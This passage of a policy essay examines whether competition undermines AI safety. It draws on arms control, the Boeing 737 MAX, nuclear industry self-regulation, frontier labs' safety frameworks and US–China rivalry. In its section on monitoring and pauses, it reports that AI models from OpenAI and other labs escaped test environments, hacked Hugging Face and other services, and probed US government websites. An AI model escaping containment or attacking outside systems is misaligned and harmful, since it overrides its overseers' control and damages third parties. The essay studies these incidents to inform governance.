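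Agreement on AI should be easier in one respect. Unlike a battleship, which threatens its owner's enemies, an AI system that escapes control may harm the company and country that built it before it harms anyone else. Each side therefore has a reason to be careful even if it doesn't expect its rival to be. The same danger restrains the winner in Armstrong's model, but it will restrain real developers only if the people in charge believe in it and act on it. The Soviet germ programme is a discouraging precedent, because its leaders covered up an accident that killed dozens of Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk and carried on for more than a decade.

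Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, make the most detailed case that traditional arms control suits AI badly. They assess a technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Rivals can check a limit from a distance if the uses look different, as with most warships and merchant ships, but they need inspectors inside facilities if the uses look alike. Such inspections may still be acceptable where the technology occupies a small niche, because an inspector in a nuclear power station, for example, learns little about the country's tanks or banking system.

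The same AI model can plan deliveries or military operations, and similar models are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector checking a country's compliance might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for using them, and could learn military and commercial secrets in the process. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would fail because states would rather compete than accept such intrusive inspections. The collection's editors report that its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence.

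The history of germ weapons supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument, since biology also has both military and civilian uses and the Biological Weapons Convention failed in the way they would predict. But their argument is mainly about limits on military AI. An agreement to slow down all frontier development would not have to separate military from civilian models, because it would cover both. Inspectors would need to know how large a training run was, or how capable the finished model was, but not what its owner meant to do with it. Inspections could still expose secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe say that the security risks of openness will inevitably outweigh the gains from restraint. That depends on how large the gains are. A government that took the risk of losing control of AI seriously might accept inspections that it would refuse if the only gain were a small saving on weapons.

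As an alternative, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards to keep military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. Members might use distinct hardware or digital markers. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched missiles and satellites from similar sites, but by the 1970s they had moved their missiles into hardened silos for protection and kept their space rockets above ground. This allowed outsiders to tell the two apart, though nobody had planned it for that purpose. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The proposal could make some AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do much less about dangerous civilian models, the main worry of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

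Other researchers find the nuclear comparison more encouraging. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), argues that the most advanced AI development depends on thousands of specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to check. He concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, also wants verification and common baseline standards, because he thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety.

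Baker and the two sceptics differ mainly over whether an inspector can confirm that a developer is complying without learning its secrets. Baker, who doesn't claim that the methods are ready, calls for research on ways to check hardware without exposing confidential information. He also wants an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly if they later wanted a treaty. SALT I gives some support to building the tools first. The United States launched its spy satellites to count Soviet missiles, with no treaty in prospect, and twelve years later the two governments were able to sign an agreement that relied on such satellites for verification.

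## Commercial rivals and safety in aviation and nuclear power

Frontier developers compete for customers, as aircraft manufacturers do, and a company with a late product loses orders. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people, is a well-documented case of how this pressure can compromise safety. American nuclear utilities, by contrast, responded to an accident in 1979 by setting up a body that still inspects and grades them all.

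### How Boeing answered the A320neo

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% greater fuel efficiency. Boeing at first declined to put new engines on its 737. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees in January 2011 that the right answer was probably an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

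That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing changed its mind, and in July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them updated 737s. An industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

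The Boeing 737 MAX needed larger engines in a different position from those on earlier 737s, which made the aircraft unstable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but Boeing let MCAS act on only one. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

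Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the new one without expensive sessions in a flight simulator. In December 2011, more than five years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably. Any new feature that pilots had to learn about therefore put that promise at risk. In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, partly because doing so would mean "a greater certification and training impact".

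In a 2012 simulator test of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when it activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test. Pilots switching to the 737 MAX needed only about two hours of computer-based training, and most didn't know that MCAS existed.

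### How far competition explains the crashes

The House committee names five causes, starting with the financial pressure on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. Rick Larsen, who chaired the committee's aviation subcommittee, told WHYY that managers had installed countdown clocks in conference rooms. The other four causes are Boeing's faulty assumptions about its technology and pilots, its concealment of information, conflicts of interest among the people who checked its designs, and its influence over FAA managers.

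The conflicts of interest arose because the FAA let Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS and concluded in a draft that Boeing had complied with the rules.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and a single case can't show how much each cause contributed. But some of their evidence suggests causes other than competition. Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, about six times the estimated cost of a new airliner, so it could have afforded more testing. After battery fires grounded an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787, in 2013, federal investigators had also found inadequate oversight and flawed safety assumptions.

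Competition best explains why Boeing updated the 737 when it did and why it wanted to avoid new training. Like the trailing team in Armstrong's model, Boeing caught up partly by taking fewer precautions, but its managers seem to have underestimated the risk, which the model assumes teams know. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, more than twice what it had expected to save by not designing a new aircraft.

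### How nuclear utilities police each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO was a powerful force in changing them.

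INPO sets standards for running a plant well that go beyond what the law requires. Utilities help to draft the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research centre. A team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities then inspects each plant. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's.

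After an inspection, the team briefs the utility's chief executive. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade and keeps its assessment confidential, according to slides that its former head James Ellis presented at Stanford University's CISAC. But Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference where utilities' chief executives see plants ranked from best to worst. The owner of a low-ranked plant must then face peers whose businesses could be ruined by an accident there.

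A poor inspection can also cost a utility money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. INPO's inspections help NEIL decide whom to insure and how much to charge.

If peer pressure and higher premiums fail, the NRC can fine a utility or revoke its licence. INPO can do neither. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that it has no legal authority over utilities. But INPO can draw on the NRC's power. Trout cites a case from Rees's book in which INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC and so got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed.

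The United States has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive puts the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so preventing shutdowns saves members money as well as reducing danger. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the government's because every utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

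### Why the utilities agreed

The utilities gave INPO power over themselves because they recognised that any one of them could harm all the others, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The public tends to blame an accident on nuclear power as a whole. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and Germany decided to abandon nuclear power.

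A shared reputation doesn't automatically make a company careful. Suppose an accident at any one of five companies would cost each of them $10 billion, and one company could prevent an accident at its own plant by spending $15 billion. It won't do so voluntarily, because it would save only $10 billion. But the other four would lose $40 billion between them, so they have reason to make it spend the money. The utilities had this reason to police each other, and INPO gave them a way to do it.

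It also helped that the utilities mostly didn't compete for customers. In 1979 a typical utility was the only seller of electricity in its area, and state officials set its prices to cover its costs. So it could spend more on safety without losing customers, and share what it had learned with other utilities without helping a competitor.

That changed around 2000, when utilities began selling about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete to supply electricity. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such research. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and without the years 2008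 and 2009 they couldn't distinguish it from chance. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

The two sides disagree about whether competition made reactors safer, but neither found that it made them more dangerous. Both relied on minor incidents because meltdowns are too rare to compare. In a 2014 summary for the LSE, Hausman warned that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe and that nuclear plants clearly always need strict regulation.

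These results are only mildly reassuring about AI, which neither study considered. The reactors were already under INPO and NRC oversight when their owners began to compete, so the sales don't show that competitors would have created such a system. The owners also had little reason to rush, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down and nobody pays extra for electricity from the company that entered the market first. Boeing, by contrast, stood to lose a major customer to a rival that had moved sooner. Competition may therefore threaten safety mainly where customers reward companies for getting to market sooner.

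A new group of nuclear companies does face a race, because a US Department of Energy pilot programme aims to start their advanced reactors by July 4, 2026. Camacho found in April that only one of the nine participating companies had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told him that businesses question any oversight that doesn't directly add to their profits. But the newcomers may also be waiting because many have only designs on paper and INPO developed its methods for much larger reactors.

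### Testing the conditions on AI companies

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, changes faster and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that voluntary initiatives can be important in AI governance too.

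Trout argues that AI companies also share a reputation. Users can compare how often chatbots make mistakes, but business customers find it hard to judge the risk of a rare disaster. An "AI Three Mile Island" could therefore turn the public against the whole industry. Each company would bear only part of that loss, so Trout expects them all to take too little care.

After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded Boeing's plane but let Airbus planes keep flying, so Airbus had less reason to police Boeing than one nuclear utility had to police another. The House committee was concerned only with aircraft, but the case suggests that AI companies would have more reason to police each other if the public blamed an accident on AI in general than if customers blamed one company and switched to another. No AI accident has yet been large enough to show which would happen.

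Unlike the utilities, AI companies compete with one another. They sell similar products to the same customers, and a safety method that one shares may reveal something useful to the others. The oil industry had a similar problem. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies learn from INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* pointed out that just 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, whereas the oil industry had many more companies, more varied technology and executives who worried about revealing proprietary techniques. Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power, and they use broadly similar methods, but they also worry about revealing secrets.

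Inspectors of AI companies would also have less evidence to work from than INPO's teams, which could count unplanned shutdowns and draw on years of experience with similar reactors. Trout notes that AI safety standards are still changing and that no company has more than a few years' experience with the technology.

Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. He works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund his research. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, doubts that nuclear power shows that insurance works. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and neither insurance nor government regulation prevented Three Mile Island. Trout accepts that the earlier insurance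 had limited success, but thinks an insurer that the companies own is better at making them police each other.

The nearest AI equivalent of INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which every major developer except xAI belonged in April 2026, according to Thomas. He notes that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates self-regulation the weakest, partly because some safeguards need a trusted outsider to certify them. This rating depends on how the paper defines self-regulation, and the paper acknowledges that an industry body with independent auditors could do better.

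Boeing's history shows that a government regulator can also fail if it relies on employees of the company it regulates. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses the 737 MAX to argue for independent private regulators under government supervision, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Hadfield and Clark warn in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the first proposal, that companies would still have powerful incentives to evade the rules.

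INPO's inspectors also include people from the industry, but they come from other utilities, which would suffer from an accident at the plant they are inspecting. This arrangement would be harder to copy in AI, because an inspector from a rival company could learn the inspected company's secrets or write a harsh report to help their own employer. The nuclear system may be moving closer to Boeing's. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and that Nieh justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

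Trout sees no reason why AI companies must wait for a disaster before they organise. The nuclear utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, even though they had a financial reason to act sooner. Since 1975, American law had required each of them to help pay for a major accident at any other's reactor.

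## What AI companies have done with their own safety commitments

Most frontier AI developers have published safety rules for themselves, though they have no equivalent of INPO's inspectors. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, describe the safeguards a company will have in place at each level of capability. The companies have rewritten them several times and usually explained the changes, so outsiders can compare the versions and check whether a company cited its rivals as the reason.

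### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, the policy was based on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

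OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But every company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise one that broke its promises.

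Competition didn't prevent this much agreement, but the agreement required little of the companies, because a promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is easy to keep while every model is well below it. OpenAI wrote in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

Anthropic attributes the spread of safety commitments partly to its own example, in line with the "race to the top" that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. Amodei says that recruits push other companies to match a responsible competitor by telling them why they turned them down, and that customers and the press sometimes do the same. Companies can also adopt safety methods that a rival has published.

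The clearest proof of imitation is in the footnotes to OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI acknowledges there that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Anthropic says some companies now also use classifiers similar to its own, which are programs that screen users' requests and models' answers for help with biological weapons. Classifiers cost more to build and run than a new type of report, so their adoption is better evidence that competition can spread safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have since made frameworks compulsory for frontier developers, and the White House accord called for outside evaluators shortly after Anthropic had committed to admitting them.

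These cases show that safety practices spread, but they don't show that recruits or customers were the cause. Amodei gives no names or numbers to show that recruits had an effect, and governments were also asking for frameworks at the time, as they did in Seoul.

The best-documented case involving customers is ambiguous. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's app, however, rose to the top of Apple's download chart, although some of the new users may have been responding to the publicity more than to the principle.

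### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework tied its safeguards to the capabilities of its own models. In April 2025 the company added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

The framework requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and remains more protective than the other developer.

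The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's stood at 8, and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards at 5. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 6, but not to 5. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower, because OpenAI would remain the more careful of the two. Companies that honour such a clause therefore can't drive the repeated lowering of standards that Armstrong and colleagues describe. But one developer without such a rule could lead all the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

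The reasoning behind the clause fits misuse better than accidents. A terrorist who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI's refusals do less good once the first is available. But an AI system escaping control is a separate danger at each company, so weakening OpenAI's safeguards would add to the total risk however careless its competitors were. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If OpenAI were one of them and weaker safeguards raised its own chance to 20%, the total would rise to 28%. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

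Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any formal adjustment. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind had adopted a broader condition two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its framework. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It also presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company takes them.

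Both clauses are good evidence that the companies had competitors in mind when they wrote their policies, because a company without rivals would have no use for them. The clauses only permit a company to weaken a safeguard in response to a competitor, so they are not evidence that either company has done so.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to delay

In October 2024 Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, distinguishes between safeguards that the company plans regardless of what others do and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

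An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
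| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong's race, where safety depends on the size of the lead, and the second resembles careful play in the assurance game. The table doesn't cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case.

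Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply if it doesn't know how careful its competitors are. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, requires it to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival's are weaker. Better verification would make Anthropic's promises apply more often, provided it showed that competitors were careful.

Anthropic wrote that "a collective action problem" had driven the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so the change was a preparation for pressure that Anthropic expected.

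In its announcement, Anthropic also described three obstacles that it would face even if no competitor overtook it. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Second, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Third, the political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic couldn't count on governments to extend its safeguards to other companies.

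The third obstacle was that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later models. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, which judged it "currently not possible" to secure models against theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services and thought that doing so would probably require help from the American national security agencies.

A company with no rivals would have faced the same inconclusive tests and the same security problem. It would eventually have had to either pause development or rewrite its promise, and its investors would probably have preferred a rewrite. But it could have waited longer, and it couldn't have argued that a pause would leave the technology to careless developers. Rivalry therefore better explains why Anthropic made its promises depend on competitors than why the old policy needed changing. Axios presents the revision as a result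 of the race, but Anthropic was refusing the Defense Department's terms at about the same time, so it wasn't giving in to every commercial pressure.

The revision also added some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and obtain an outside review of some of these reports. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the report. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover, which doesn't oblige it to pause.

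### Changes that companies explained in other ways

Anthropic and OpenAI have also loosened their policies without mentioning rivals. Four examples come from their own lists of changes:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lets six months of improvements to a model accumulate before a full reassessment, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing and better methods |
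| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger comes from large numbers of users |
| July 2026 | Anthropic guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

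A company without competitors could have given any of these reasons, and some are good. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and political manipulation is hard to measure in those terms. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its other policies. Anthropic's point about testing is plausible, since a hurried test every three months may reveal less than a careful one every six.

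Rivalry may still have played a part that the companies didn't mention, since fewer assessments save time, which matters more in a race. But even without rivals, any company about to be held to a demanding standard has a reason to narrow it, and Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models. Both companies have also openly cited rivals elsewhere, so they had no obvious need to hide that reason here.

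### Shorter tests and a warning about monitoring

A company can also leave its policy unchanged but put less effort into following it. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's framework from that month partly explains this. New methods let the company improve its models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, along with occasional deeper studies by experts.

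Automation can make a short review as informative as a longer one, at least for questions that a computer can mark, but not when the review depends on a laboratory study or on an expert who needs weeks to find an unexpected weakness. The reports therefore raise a fair concern about the quality of short reviews but don't settle it. They also don't show how much of the hurry came from competition, because a company that can improve its product every few months will want to sell the improvement even if nobody else has a similar one.

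Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also attacked four other services.

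*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers report a weakness. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster as its models became more capable, and said it had slowed some of its development.

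The newspaper had seen the employees' messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. OpenAI's own account also supports part of the warning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which models could use tools. It had therefore misjudged where the danger was.

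The executives' reported answer was about a release date and didn't mention a competitor. Release dates may reflect competition, but they also reflect investors' expectations and promises to customers. But 杨 quotes Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, as saying that OpenAI's security is what one would expect from a laboratory that grew very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than about protecting its systems. Saxe was judging from outside, and rapid growth alone could have weakened security.

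Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A company in a race could have used that computing power to get ahead, but a company with no rivals would also have wanted to save it. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside computers. All four companies are in the same race, and they are also all using containment methods that nobody had tried on such capable models.

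### Pauses while rivals kept working

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, which shows that competition does not make it impossible for a company to slow down alone. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI said that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

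OpenAI also slowed work on a model called Astra after early evidence that it might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI's framework calls Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI allowed some work on Astra to continue under tighter controls but kept a significant number of other tasks paused. It did not invoke the clause about careless rivals when explaining these decisions.

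The second pause came in late September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had stopped training its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

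Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote about this again in November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they said that OpenAI had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. They also argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

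These pauses are strong evidence against the claim that a company can never slow down before its rivals do. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's result that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, whatever its rival does, once the danger to its own profits is high enough. OpenAI's models had attacked other organisations, so further incidents could bring the company lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Condon also notes that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Any one company faces much less of this pressure over a disaster that has not yet happened and would hurt everyone.

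The cost of the pauses is harder to judge, because OpenAI is the only source for it and has published no figure. A company can also keep selling its existing products while training is paused. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented a large set of new products at its developer conference only days after the September announcement. On the day of the conference, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that he also saw shareholders as a source of pressure, one that could exist even without competitors.

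Anthropic's claims of restraint are similarly hard to check. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission, but he doesn't estimate how much. OpenAI's two pauses are better documented, but both followed incidents involving its own models, so they don't show whether a company would stop for months before anything had gone wrong, as Anthropic's original policy might have required.

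## Rivalry between the United States and China

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 while its American rivals kept working. A law requiring every American developer to slow down at once could remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so people who accept that companies need a common rule may still oppose one for fear that China would overtake the United States.

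### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then make many years' progress in a single year. He argued that the country that got superintelligence this way would have a decisive economic and military advantage, like the one American-led forces had over an Iraqi army with older equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought China could catch up by building huge data centres or stealing American models, and that an authoritarian government with superintelligence would threaten the survival of the free world.

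Aschenbrenner also took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and it was one of his reasons for wanting a lead. A country two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety, but a two-month lead leaves almost no time for it. He therefore wanted AI companies to guard their models much more closely, since theft could quickly eliminate a lead.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued against slowing down in September 2026, on the day Amodei called for a slower pace. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley warned that a slowdown would let adversaries with no qualms about safety catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get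 rules that favour them. The dare is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but it fits poorly with the warning about adversaries, because a voluntary American slowdown would help China as much as a compulsory one.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research centre, used the same reasoning to argue against a moratorium on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, it pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

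The argument for racing works only if superintelligence would be decisive and China is willing and able to build it soon. It also requires that Chinese developers would keep going if American ones slowed down, and that a Chinese victory would be worse than the added risk of disaster from racing.

### How the lead limits pacing

Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese victory but thinks the United States can slow down somewhat. He wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". If American companies slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. In November Amodei added that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

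Suppose American developers are six months ahead, so that Chinese developers working at the Americans' full speed would need six months to reach today's American level. The table shows how long different American slowdowns could last under this limit before the Chinese developers caught up. It also shows the delay gained, which is how much later the Americans would reach a given capability than at full speed.

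| American speed | Time until a full-speed rival catches up | Delay gained | Time until a rival at 75% speed catches up | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 6 months | Never | No limit |

If the leader slows down while its rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up once the total delay equals the lead. This is true of both a pause and a gentle slowdown, though the slowdown lasts longer. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. A six-month lead is too short to provide that much time.

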